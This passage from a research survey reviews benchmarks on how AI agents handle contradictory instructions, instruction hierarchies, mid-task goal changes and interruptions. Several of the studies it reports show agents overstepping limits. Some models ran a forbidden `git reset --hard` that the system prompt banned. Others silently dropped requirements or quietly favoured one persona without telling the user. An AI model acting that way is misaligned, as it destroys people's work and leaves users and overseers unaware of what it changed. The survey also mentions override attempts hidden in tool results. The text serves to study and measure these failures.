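An agent can sometimes find a missing fact by searching, but when two requirements contradict each other, it has to drop or relax something the user asked for, and the user needs to know what. HiL-Bench includes contradictions among the gaps it deliberately puts in its tasks, but it also provides someone who knows how to resolve them correctly. The experiments in this section mostly leave the model to handle the conflict by itself.

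### What counts as a correct response

The right response depends on who gave the conflicting instructions. The table uses the furniture company again.

| Kind of conflict | Example | A correct response | What a grader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's instructions can't all be met | The manager wants returns subtracted and a total that matches the €4.6 million in the press release | Ask her, or choose one and tell her | Whether the reply points out the conflict |
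| The sources have different ranks | The company's standing instructions ban customer names in reports, and the manager asks for them | Follow the company's rule and say what is missing | Whether the agent followed the higher-ranking source |
| The sources are equals | One director wants gross sales, another wants net sales | Ask them to settle it, or show both figures | Whether the reply discloses the conflict, and which side it favours |

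Developers usually put their standing instructions in a "system prompt", which the user may not see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, sets out a chain of command for reconciling instructions, with the platform (OpenAI itself) first, then the developer, then the user. An agent with such a ranking doesn't need to ask which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

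According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, when instructions at the same level of authority conflict, explicit ones take priority over implicit ones, then later ones over earlier ones. Favouring later instructions works well when someone has changed her mind, but less well when two directors disagree, because the order in which they wrote doesn't determine who is right.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, sort replies to contradictory requests into four codes:

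- **No mention:** the model does the work and says nothing about the conflict.
- **Ask:** it points out the conflict and waits for an answer.
- **Resolve and say so:** it points out the conflict, makes a choice and does the work.
- **Other:** it declines for some unrelated reason.

He and colleagues think asking is the best of these because it leaves the choice with the user. For a one-page report, though, the manager might prefer a finished draft with a note that the total doesn't match the press release. Asking is more clearly right when the agent is about to do something it can't undo.

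### Finding a conflict when told to look

ConInstruct starts from 100 writing tasks, such as emails, stories and reviews. GPT-4o added requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, then wrote others to contradict them. The conflicts fall into nine types, six within one kind of requirement and three between kinds. One email, for example, must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators revised pairs that might not really conflict, such as "150–200 words" and "brief", since a writer could satisfy both.

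He and colleagues first asked models whether each instruction contained a conflict. They scored the answers by F1, calculated from precision and recall as in HiL-Bench's Ask-F1. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 87.3%.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answers yes would get about 67% on most of the test sets. Claude's results also imply many false alarms. On five of the nine conflict types it scored 88.5%, which is the score for finding all 100 conflicts and wrongly reporting 26 more:

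F1 = 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 26) ≈ 88.5%

Claude's scores on the other four types are consistent with the same 26 false alarms. It therefore found about 99% of the conflicts, but also reported a conflict in roughly a quarter of the instructions that had none.

The models behaved very differently when He and colleagues gave them the contradictory instructions to carry out. With one or two conflicts in the request, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, asking about the conflict in 36% and openly resolving it in 9%. Some models mentioned the problem more often when a request contained more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of replies when there were one or two conflicts and in 64% when there were five or six.

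Recognising a conflict is evidently different from disclosing it. But the direct question, unlike an ordinary request, also prompts the model to look for a conflict. A model that doesn't report a conflict may have detected it, or may never have checked for one.

He and colleagues tried to close the gap with a prompt that told models to look for conflicts and ask about them. GPT-4o then asked about 96% of single conflicts, up from 1%, but it also asked about imaginary conflicts in 40% of the requests without conflicts. Across the four models tested, this false-alarm rate ranged from 22% to 53%. If one request in ten contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask about 96 real conflicts and 360 imaginary ones in every 1,000 requests.

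When models chose between conflicting requirements without telling the user, they tended to follow the later one. Some of those choices would be correct under OpenAI's rule that later instructions override earlier ones, but the user still wouldn't know that the model had dropped a requirement.

### Contradictions that take some working out

*VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test of how well models follow instructions about videos, includes Conflict-100, a set of 100 tasks whose conflicts are subtler than a request for both five sentences and ten. Each task has two or three requirements that can't all be met, but removing any one makes the rest possible. One cooking task requires the response to mention visible ingredients, but also requires every substantive noun phrase to refer only to a person or a utensil.

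Ten models received the videos and instructions with no hint that anything was wrong. Only 60 of their 1,000 responses detected a conflict, and 54 of those identified every requirement involved. In 65 of the 100 items, no model detected the conflict. In the other 35, an average of fewer than two models detected it.

Xu and colleagues then read 152 responses that were well formed and accurate about the video. In 60.5% of them, the model satisfied a convenient part of the request and overlooked or broke the rest. Only nine showed any awareness of the conflict. Of the 25 responses that clearly favoured either a positive requirement or a prohibition, 23 followed the positive requirement. This tendency is worrying if the prohibition is meant to prevent harm.

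Nobody asked these models directly about the conflicts, so the 6% detection rate could be low as much because they didn't notice the conflicts as because they didn't report them. Seven of the ten models were also fairly small, and even the best model met every requirement in only 53% of the ordinary tasks, where the requirements didn't conflict.

Flawed items may account for some of the silence. Separate copies of GPT-5.6 wrote and reviewed the items, and if both overlooked a way to satisfy an instruction, the item would be counted as an undetected conflict even though no conflict existed. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a way to guard against this in coding tasks. It derives one set of requirements from the task description and another from the tests, then uses the proof checker Lean to certify that nothing can satisfy both. On SWE-bench tasks with conflicts, it detected up to 72.8% of the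 conflicts and certified up to 51.1%. Most of the difficulty was in matching the two sets of requirements, since checking a finished proof is comparatively easy. Requirements about tone or emphasis would be even harder to express formally.

### When one source outranks another

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle conflicting instructions in 32 coding tasks. Each task has one contradiction between two of three sources: the system prompt, the user's request, and a file of the project's coding rules. Ding and colleagues did not rank the sources in advance. An LLM judge read what each of eight models did and recorded which source the model had followed.

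| Conflict | Source followed more often overall | How often, from lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt against user request | Neither consistently | System prompt: 36–60% |
| System prompt against project file | System prompt | 61–94% |
| User request against project file | User request | 67–96% |

When instructions conflicted, every model followed the system prompt and the user more often than the project file. OpenAI's chain of command ranks developers above users. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which followed that ranking most often, broke it in about 40% of the conflicts between system prompt and user.

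That average combines trivial conflicts with serious ones. In one scenario, the system prompt forbids `git reset --hard`, a command that can destroy a programmer's recent work, and the user asks for it. Six of the eight models never ran it. Doubao Seed 1.8 ran it in 75% of cases, and ChatGLM-4.6 ran it every time, after taking precautions such as checking the project's status. In another scenario, the system prompt sets a limit of 300 words and the user wants as much detail as possible. No model kept to the limit more than 67% of the time. Most models seem to consider what could go wrong as well as the rank of whoever gave the instruction, and a score based only on rank doesn't measure this.

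The set is too small for close comparisons between models. For conflicts between the system prompt and the project file, the percentages are mostly multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests six tasks with three runs each. A single run can therefore change a model's result by almost six percentage points.

Larger benchmarks specify which instructions take priority and grade models on following that order. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which on average followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request 84.6% of the time. Their overall scores, which also cover conflicting instructions hidden in tool results, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Many of these conflicts are attempts to override a rule, so the benchmark is partly a security test.

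*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests conflicts that aren't hostile, such as whether to indent code by two spaces or four. A number beside each instruction gives its priority, with up to 12 levels. Frontier models passed only about 40% of the tasks, but the pass mark is strict. Once the conflicts are resolved, a typical coding task has six style rules to follow, and a model with a 90% chance of following each one would follow all six only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) splits the job into identifying the instructions, working out which remain in force, and writing a response that obeys them. A pass rate alone doesn't show which of these steps went wrong.

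### Silent arbitration between equals

Ranking instructions by authority can't resolve a conflict between two instructions of equal authority. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested this case by giving models two opposing personas in one system prompt, with no rule for choosing between them. They used eight pairs, including a buyer who wants the lowest price with a seller who wants the highest, and a risk-taker with a risk-avoider.

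Five small to mid-sized models responded to 20 ordinary tasks for each pair of personas, such as deciding whether to bet a day's income at the horse races. Half of the tasks leaned towards each persona, so that the set wouldn't favour either. Lee and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the two personas were compatible. An LLM judge then coded how far each response acknowledged the conflict.

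| What the response says | Direct question | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| The two personas can't both be fully satisfied | 33% | 7% |
| There is a tension, without saying that | 63% | 43% |
| Nothing about a tension | 4% | 50% |

When asked directly, models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of answers and stated outright that the personas were incompatible in 33%. In task responses, the figures were 50% and 7%. Comparing the 96% with the 7% would exaggerate the gap, because the 96% includes much weaker statements. The code for mentioning a tension also covers responses that raise it only to dismiss it, such as "they may seem contradictory, but…".

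Lee and colleagues conclude that an inability to recognise conflicts can't fully explain why the models didn't mention them. This is convincing, since the same models could describe the conflict when asked, but they may still have overlooked it while working. The judge saw only the final response, so the study can't distinguish overlooking a conflict from noticing it without reporting it.

To fix the problem, a model that overlooks conflicts needs to check the instructions before it starts, whereas one that already detects them needs to learn to report them.

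The 96% may also contain some false alarms. All eight pairs were chosen because they conflict, so nobody knows how often these models would report a tension between two compatible personas. Claude's 26 false alarms in ConInstruct suggest such reports could be fairly common.

The prompts also gave the models reasons not to mention the conflict. Two of the three ways of presenting the personas told the model to respond as a single person, and the third asked for an answer from one "combined identity", so a model that discussed its conflicting instructions would be breaking character. The user hadn't written those instructions, and a developer might not want the model to reveal them. In the buyer and seller case, though, the user has a strong interest in knowing about the conflict, because advice about a price is worth little if it might come from the other side.

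Models sided with one persona in 45% of task responses, blended the two in 30%, presented them separately in 23%, and refused or asked which to follow in 2%. The judge model rated each response on a scale from −2 (fully one persona) to +2 (fully the other), and 35% of the apparent compromises scored away from the midpoint, meaning they favored one persona. The share was 54% with a second judge model, so the true figure is uncertain.

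Digit counts support the finding of a hidden lean for one pair of personas, a quantitative analyst and a plain-speaking explainer. Models given only the analyst persona wrote about 12 to 18 digits per 100 words. When given both, they wrote far fewer, including in responses that the judge hadn't marked as siding with the explainer.

The way the conflict was presented also changed how models handled it. They were more likely to give two separate views when the prompt described two personas side by side, and more likely to take one side when it merged the traits into one description. On average, 28% of responses would have to change category to make the results for one presentation match those for another, compared with 3% for rewordings of the same presentation. A benchmark that presents its conflicts in only one way could therefore misrepresent how a model usually resolves them.

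### Trade-offs between cost, time and people

Most of these conflicts are contradictions that test makers wrote on purpose, whereas conflicts at work are often matters of degree. The manager may want the sales report quickly, cheaply and with every figure checked. These demands don't contradict each other, but each extra hour of checking delays the report and costs money. The agent has to find out how much delay she would accept for a given gain in accuracy, and a grader has to know the answer.

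Benchmarks that measure both cost and quality mostly test whether an agent is economical, not whether it can handle conflicting requirements, such as a customer's wish for a cheap hotel and a short walk to the station. *HotelQuEST* (2026) scores agents on 214 hotel searches by answer quality, running cost and response time. It found that agents often used a lot of extra computation for small gains in quality. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a group of benchmarks that compare quality and cost while holding the tasks, tools and prices fixed.

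Conflicts between people have received more attention. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an agent serving several people as choosing the action a that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Here U₁(a) is how well the action serves the first person, and w₁ is how much that person's interests count. The agent must also obey fixed rules, for instance about who may see salaries. In one scenario, a chief executive orders the company to stop developing new models, while an engineer asks to continue. The chief executive has more authority, so the expected answer is clearly to stop.

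Conflicting requests made the work harder even when the priorities were settled. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its instructions correctly in 94.2% of cases when people's requests were compatible and in 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell less, from 94.2% to 91.2%. Scheduling a meeting around several people's calendars was harder still. GLM-5.3 did best of the 26 models on this task, succeeding 80.1% of the time.

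Yang and colleagues fix all the weights in advance. They say they test compliance with explicit policies and leave more general trade-offs to future work. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, also decide in advance whom the agent should serve. Their 75 conversations test whether the agent stays loyal to the person it represents while dealing with someone whose interests may differ, such as a vendor.

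A designer could test a real trade-off by giving a simulated user a hidden exchange rate, such as €200 per day of delay, and checking whether the agent asks about it or offers suitable options. τ-bench includes a simpler case, in which the simulated user Mei Davis prefers whichever choice saves her more money. Many managers, however, have never decided what a day's delay is worth, so their requests are ill-defined.

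## Experiments that interrupt or change the task midway

In most of the experiments so far, the user wants the same thing throughout, even if the agent has to work out what it is. In a goal revision, the user changes what they want partway through, as when the furniture company's manager switches from sales by region to sales by product line.

By then the agent has already acted, and it may have saved a draft in the board's shared folder, where a board member could open it unless the agent replaces it. The agent also has to drop a requirement that has shaped all its work so far, while keeping the ones that still apply, even if the manager doesn't repeat them. The difficulty also depends on when the message arrives. It adds almost no work if the agent hasn't opened the ledger yet, but once the page is finished, the agent has to redo most of it.

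Gulati and colleagues supplied clarifications late, which raises the same timing problem but doesn't require the agent to disregard anything it was told earlier.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

The simplest experiments of this kind involve no files or websites. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted reasoning models during the long working that these models write before they answer. They first ran each model once on a maths or programming problem to measure the length of its working. They then cut the working off at points between 10% and 90% of that length, added a message, and let the model continue.

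Some messages ended the model's reasoning and required an answer, some were requests to hurry, and others changed the problem. In one programming task, a jury's scores initially range from 0 to y, and the update changes the minimum to 1. Wu and colleagues made these tasks by altering existing problems. Each update restores the original problem, so the published answer is still correct.

Updates lowered performance by up to 60%, and late updates lowered it the most. About 80% of the errors came from what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questions whether the update is right and continues with the old problem. When asked to hurry on hard problems, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. When a message ended the reasoning early, models often continued it inside the answer, which could then be ten times its normal length.

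Adding a short note to the update reduced the self-doubt. The note, written as if by the model, stated that the model had verified that the update came from the user. It removed the loss on two sets of easier maths problems and reduced it on harder maths and programming. Part of the self-doubt probably arose because the updates appeared inside the model's working, where a user can't normally write. The models did better when the update arrived as an ordinary user message than when it appeared in their working without the note. The 60% figure may therefore overstate the problem for people using a normal chat window.

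Continuing usually took less computation than starting again. With the added assurance, OpenAI's GPT-OSS was about equally accurate on programming problems whether the update came early or late, and its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the uninterrupted length. The main experiments used only models with openly available weights, because commercial services don't let researchers insert text into a model's reasoning. The tasks also didn't require the models to repair anything outside their own text.

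### Customers who move on to another request

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested goal changes in customer service. It reports 2,835 task sequences, nine for each of 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A simulated customer works through an ordered list of goals, such as proving their identity, reviewing transactions and disputing a charge.

The main new measure is recovery time. It is the number of turns from when the customer changes goals until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it first uses a relevant tool, and until it achieves the new goal. If the customer changes goals at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5.

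On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. However, Rana and colleagues count a change as recovered if the agent acknowledges it and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if the agent never achieves the new goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a recovery rate of 79.2%, lower than GPT-4o's, but a higher task score (69.9% against 59.5%).

These models are old now, and the changes were fairly mild. The customer often moves on to the next request after a helpful step or when the agent asks whether there is anything else, so the agent may have little work to discard. The customer also often announces the change, whereas Drift-Bench++ includes unannounced changes.

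### Additions, revisions and retractions on websites

InterruptBench tests changes that arrive while an agent is using a website. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built it from 165 tasks on copies of a forum, a code-sharing site, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. Each task has three versions:

- **Addition:** the first request leaves out a detail, and the user supplies it later.
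- **Revision:** the first request contains a mistake, and the user corrects it.
- **Retraction:** the first request contains an extra requirement, and the user withdraws it.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the altered requests and the later messages, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The first request and the later message together always amount to the original benchmark task, so the original grader still works. The "new" goal is therefore always the original task, and the first request is an altered version of it.

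To time the message, Zou and colleagues let the agent finish the first request and count its actions. They then replay the first 60% of those actions, insert the message, and let the agent continue. As a baseline, they also record how the agent does without the message, but score that run against the final goal. An agent that ignored every message would score about the same as this baseline.

The table shows the success rates without and with the message, calculated from the published counts of tasks.

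| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Agents clearly used the messages. The gain was largest for revisions, because an agent that acts on a mistaken request almost never reaches the right result. It was smallest for retractions, where Opus solved 30% of the tasks without being told it could drop the extra requirement. Each message was supposed to be essential to solving the task, but presumably an agent could meet some of the extra requirements and still reach the right answer.

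Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions is a persistent bottleneck. Their results don't establish this, because the study has no condition in which models get all the information at the start. Opus might have solved only about 55% of the tasks in that condition too. The table gives some reason to suspect this, since each model has nearly the same success rate whichever kind of change it faces. The difficulty of the underlying web tasks would explain that pattern better than the difficulty of the changes.

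The researchers also measured how quickly agents succeed after a message. Their success curve is

SR(k) = tasks completed within k actions of the message / all tasks

For additions, Opus reached a success rate of about 50% within 10 actions and 55% within 30. The other models' success rates also rose little after about 10 actions.

The messages changed how much models wrote more than how many actions they took. With an addition, Haiku wrote an average of 5,595 tokens per task, compared with 3,896 without the message, but took almost the same number of actions. Opus wrote only 138 tokens more. Much of Haiku's extra text went into tasks that it failed both with and without the message. Retractions, which told the model it could drop the extra requirement, reduced effort. Opus took eight fewer actions after one, presumably because it stopped looking for something that didn't exist.

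In a further experiment, the first request had several faults and the user corrected them one message at a time. Opus solved 5% of the tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message also supplies information the agent needs, so these figures don't show that more interruptions help. Opus did worse with three messages than it had with the single messages in the main experiment, which may mean that corrections are harder to combine when they are spread over several messages. DeepSeek's success rate fell slightly between the second message and the third.

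An agent's earlier work can interfere when the user updates a task. In one map task, the user asks how walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University compare, and later adds that the journey starts at a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in the "From" field, so it reports times for the wrong route.

Zou and colleagues describe the messages in InterruptBench as informational, and say that they don't reset the website or invalidate progress. An agent may have to fill in a field again, but it doesn't have to switch to a different task or reverse a purchase.

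### Changes tied to stages of the task

*DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tests newer models with more complicated changes. Its 181 tasks are adapted from two existing sets of web tasks. Online-Mind2Web mostly involves finding things on a single site, while Mind2Web 2 requires longer research. The average task has about seven requirements, which the user gives in three or four messages.

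A user might ask for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles, then add that it must be nonstop (an additive revision) or ask for an overnight flight instead (an unconditional override). In a conditional override, the user could say that overnight flights are acceptable if daytime ones cost over $150 more, so the agent has to check the prices to find out whether its goal has changed. The set has 76 tasks with additive revisions, 62 with unconditional overrides and 43 with conditional ones.

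Each change arrives when the agent reaches a milestone, a stage that any successful attempt at the current goal must pass through. For the flight, this could be when the agent has seen the search results. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, checks after each step whether the agent has reached the milestone. If the agent reports that it has finished before all the changes have arrived, the software delivers the next one and the task continues.

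Zhang, Zhou and colleagues score each run in several ways:

- **Requirements met** is the average share of the active requirements that the agent satisfies. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judges them from the final answer and the pages the agent visited.
- **Full success** is the share of tasks in which the agent satisfies every one.
- **Immediate response** is the share of changes after which the agent's next three actions fit the new goal.
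- **Efficiency** multiplies the requirements met by the share of the 100-step budget left over. An agent that meets 80% of the requirements in 25 steps scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

| Model | Requirements met | Full success | Immediate response | Average steps | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 66.8% | 43.0 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 69.4% | 33.1 | 0.522 |
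| Qwen3.8 Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 68.4% | 50.9 | 0.410 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 68.3% | 43.8 | 0.448 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 68.8% | 24.9 | 0.477 |

GPT-6.1 Sol used the fewest steps and had the lowest full success rate, so it may have stopped too soon. The order of the other four is uncertain, because with 181 tasks the margin of error is about seven percentage points. DeepSeek leads Gemini by only one task. The same DeepSeek model also helped construct the tasks and graded the answers, which may have favoured it.

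The immediate response scores hardly differ between models and don't predict success very well. When DeepSeek responded properly to a change, it went on to meet 68% of the requirements concerned, compared with 64% when it didn't. Three actions may be too few to judge by, because a sensible agent could finish reading a page before acting on a new instruction.

Conditional overrides were not consistently harder than other changes. On the Online-Mind2Web tasks, Gemini met 90% of the requirements with conditional overrides and 76% with unconditional ones. One possible reason is that the old requirement still applies when the condition isn't met, so the agent can carry on as before. Agents sometimes failed at the last step. In one run, the agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but then chose the more expensive one.

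### Are the changes themselves the problem?

Low scores on DynaRev could come from the changes or from the difficulty of the tasks. To find out which, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents all the requirements at the start of 30 additive tasks. Across the five models, giving the requirements gradually instead improved 48 of the 150 results, worsened 42 and left 60 the same. Claude did worse with gradual delivery, while GPT and Qwen did better. The average change across all models and both task sources was only about one percentage point.

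New requirements that only add to the old ones therefore seem to do little harm on average, though agents usually needed more steps. The experiment did not include overrides, in which the agent has to drop an earlier requirement.

The IntentFlux benchmark, from *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), turns 125 programming, maths, database, writing and tool-use tasks into conversations in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements before asking for the result. Eight models fully solved 58–64% of the tasks when the final requirements came in a single message, 29–45% after a conversation with few changes, and 18–26% after one with many.

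Long conversations might cause such a drop by themselves, so the researchers made a control version with the same number of turns and no changes. The average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for the long conversation without changes, and 0.469 with changes, so most of the loss must come from the changes. But the hardest conversations average about 37 turns, and few users replace and withdraw so many requirements. In InterruptBench, agents handled one clear correction about as well as one added detail, so dropping old requirements may only become a serious problem as they accumulate.

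### Rewriting the request or starting again

When a user changes a request, the software around the agent could combine all the messages into one up-to-date request. For the sales report, that request would be for net sales by product line, with no mention of regions. The software could also clear the agent's record of earlier steps, or reset the browser and begin again. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared six combinations of these options, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a subset of the DynaRev tasks.

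| What happens after each change | Requirements met | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent simply continues | 64.7% | 50.3 | 807,000 |
| Rewrite the request | 71.8% | 44.9 | 659,000 |
| Clear the history | 64.8% | 53.6 | 667,000 |
| Clear the history and rewrite | 66.3% | 52.8 | 673,000 |
| Reset the browser | 58.6% | 59.7 | 692,000 |
| Reset the browser and rewrite | 52.5% | 61.5 | 844,000 |

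The two rows with a browser reset also clear the history. Rewriting only the request gave the best result at the lowest cost. Resetting the browser was worse than only clearing the history, so keeping the pages the agent had opened and the filters it had set evidently helped. The fixed limit of 100 steps also puts resets at a disadvantage, since the agent has to use some of those steps to repeat earlier work. The exact differences are uncertain because the experiment used only one model and a subset of tasks. It is particularly hard to explain why rewriting would help in an open browser and hurt after a reset.

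The IntentFlux results support rewriting. Two existing methods of summarising a long conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, compared with 0.367 for leaving the conversation unchanged. A summary can keep both the old value and the new one, so the model still has to work out which applies. Zhang, Cao and colleagues used a separate model to maintain a list of current requirements and remove conclusions that depended on withdrawn ones, which raised the score to 0.467. Supplying the exact final requirements raised it to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a single message. The old conversation remained available in that test, and its outdated material probably still influenced the answers.

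*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) directly scores whether an agent keeps the right parts of its earlier work, which InterruptBench and DynaRev do not. It covers a related situation, in which an agent delegates parts of a job to other agents and their reports arrive while it is working. For each report, a hidden list specifies what the agent must change, leave alone, avoid doing and check again.

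Nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100. They averaged only 8.6 on duplicate reports, which add no new evidence and mostly require the agent to leave its work unchanged. These scores are somewhat harsh, because an agent got zero if it finished before the report arrived. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plans after every report raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. A similar list of what to change and what to keep would work for goal revisions.

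### When should the change arrive?

An invented example shows how much the timing rule matters. Two agents are preparing the sales report. The quick one needs 20 actions in all and finishes the regional table after 8. The careful one reads more files first, needs 30 actions in all, and finishes the table after 24. The manager then asks for sales by product line instead of by region.

| Timing rule | Quick agent | Careful agent |
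|---|---|---|
| After 10 actions | Table finished | Still reading files |
| At 60% of an earlier run | After 12 actions, table finished | After 18 actions, table unfinished |
| When the regional table is finished | After 8 actions | After 24 actions |

Under InterruptBench's 60% rule, only the quick agent has a finished table to replace, so a better score for the careful agent might only mean that it had less to redo. DynaRev's rule gives both agents the same finished table, but not the same number of remaining actions. If both have a limit of 40 actions, the quick agent has 32 left and the careful one has 16.

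Real runs vary at least this much. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured how far through the initial task each agent was when it reached the first milestone. The average was 57%, close to the 60% that InterruptBench uses, but the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points. In nearly half the tasks, the agents that reached the milestone earliest and latest were more than 40 points apart.

Milestones take extra work, because somebody has to define them and a language model has to recognise them. Two people checked 30 cases, and one judged that the change had arrived at the right step in 90% of them, the other in 77%. InterruptBench's rule needs only an earlier run to measure, not a judgement about whether a milestone has been reached. The simplest rule is to interrupt after a fixed number of steps, which *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does in desktop software such as video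 editors.

The best rule for timing a change depends on the situation the designer wants to imitate. A user who changes her mind after seeing the first search results is reacting to a stage of the work, so the change should be tied to a milestone. A change decided in a board meeting could reach the agent at any time, so the designer should test it at several points in the task.

InterruptBench tests how the timing of a message sent during a task affects a model's score. Opus scored 57% when the message came 80% of the way through the task and 47% when it came 20% of the way through, while Sonnet did worse with late messages. Zou and colleagues conclude that large models cope better with late changes and small models with early ones, but the evidence is weak. The published results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical at three of the four positions, including the scores on each website, and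 Mistral's last row is identical to Qwen's, so some of these rows are probably copying errors.

### Side tasks, pauses and undoing

People also interrupt work with unrelated requests. The manager might ask the agent to find a phone number and then expect it to return to the report. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this for agents that move through simulated buildings. The agent finishes its current step, carries out an inserted task and returns to the original list. Sometimes a third task interrupts the inserted one. But when the agent returns, the benchmark gives it the next instruction again, so it doesn't have to remember where it stopped.

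Tests of pausing and resuming mostly involve voice assistants. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), some users pause the assistant or ask it something while it is reading out a five-item report, and others withdraw a task while it is running. *IHBench* (2026) covers interruptions to structured conversations such as insurance claims. If the caller cuts in to correct an address, the assistant should record the correction and resume at the right step. Neither situation closely resembles an agent returning to a spreadsheet that colleagues edited over the weekend.

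Experiments on handovers come closer, because the new agent has to work out what has already happened. *Handoff Debt* (2026) measures how much effort a coding agent spends when it takes over another agent's unfinished repair, and *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) compares different models taking over from the same point. But the goal stays the same in both.

Developers train agents for some of these situations. The training data for the research agent *Apodex 1.1* (2026) includes commands to pause, resume and cancel, as well as unrelated side questions. Public benchmarks for office and web agents don't yet seem to test the same range of interruptions.

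Requests to undo finished work have received the least attention. DeskCraft includes users who ask for corrections after the agent says it has finished, and the two strongest models handled explicit corrections better than interruptions. But correcting a file is different from restoring everything to its earlier state. *UndoBench* (2026) has 36 workflows that test recovery from technical faults injected by the researchers, and none includes a user who changes their mind. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and notes that τ-bench doesn't score whether an agent can trace and undo a wrong action.

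A basic test would be fairly easy to build. After the agent has changed several records, the simulated customer could ask it to undo everything. The grader would compare the final database with the starting one, just as τ-bench's grader already compares the final database with the intended result. For actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email, the grader would also need to check that the agent tells the customer what it couldn't undo.

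## Experiments on whether systems notice that the problem is framed wrongly

In the wrongly framed version of the sales report, the furniture company's manager asks for sales by region, although sales rose in every region and profits fell because of freight costs.

Different versions of this mistake call for different abilities:

- The manager asks for a forecast of "demand", and the ledger records both orders and deliveries. The agent should notice that the request doesn't settle which of them to predict.
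- She asks which region's sales fell. The agent should reject the false premise that any did.
- She asks for regional sales, as before. The agent should propose a better problem, such as finding out why profits fell.

Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly whether systems notice open choices and false premises, but they have done little on proposing better problems.

### A target and its decoy

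In a typical data-science task, an agent gets a table of past records and has to build a program that predicts one column, the target, for new records. Benchmarks normally name the target and the measure of success. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) makes the target ambiguous in 51 tasks from DSBench, a set of table-based prediction tasks, and removes the success measure from 61 tasks in MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The original task serves as the full-information condition, and the original grader marks both versions.

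One DSBench task concerns a bike-sharing scheme. The original request is to predict the number of rentals in each hour, and the table lists that number in a column named `count`, alongside the weather and the type of day. The researchers renamed this column `val_1`, added an invented column named `val_2`, and replaced the other names with codes such as `f_01`. The new request is simply to predict a "value". (In 20 of the 51 tasks, the real target is `val_2` instead.)

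The invented column, or decoy, has to look as plausible as the real one. If it contained random numbers, an agent could find the real target by testing which column the weather helps to predict. The researchers therefore built each decoy in three steps:

1. They chose features with only a weak connection to the real target, put them on a common scale and added them up, which gave every record a score.
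2. They ranked the records by this score and handed out the real target's values in the same order, with the smallest value going to the lowest score.
3. They added random noise until a standard prediction program did about equally well on both columns.

Four invented hours show how the second step works:

| Hour | Real rentals | Score | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.3 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.8 | 95 |
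| 3 | 210 | −0.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 95 | 1.2 | 210 |

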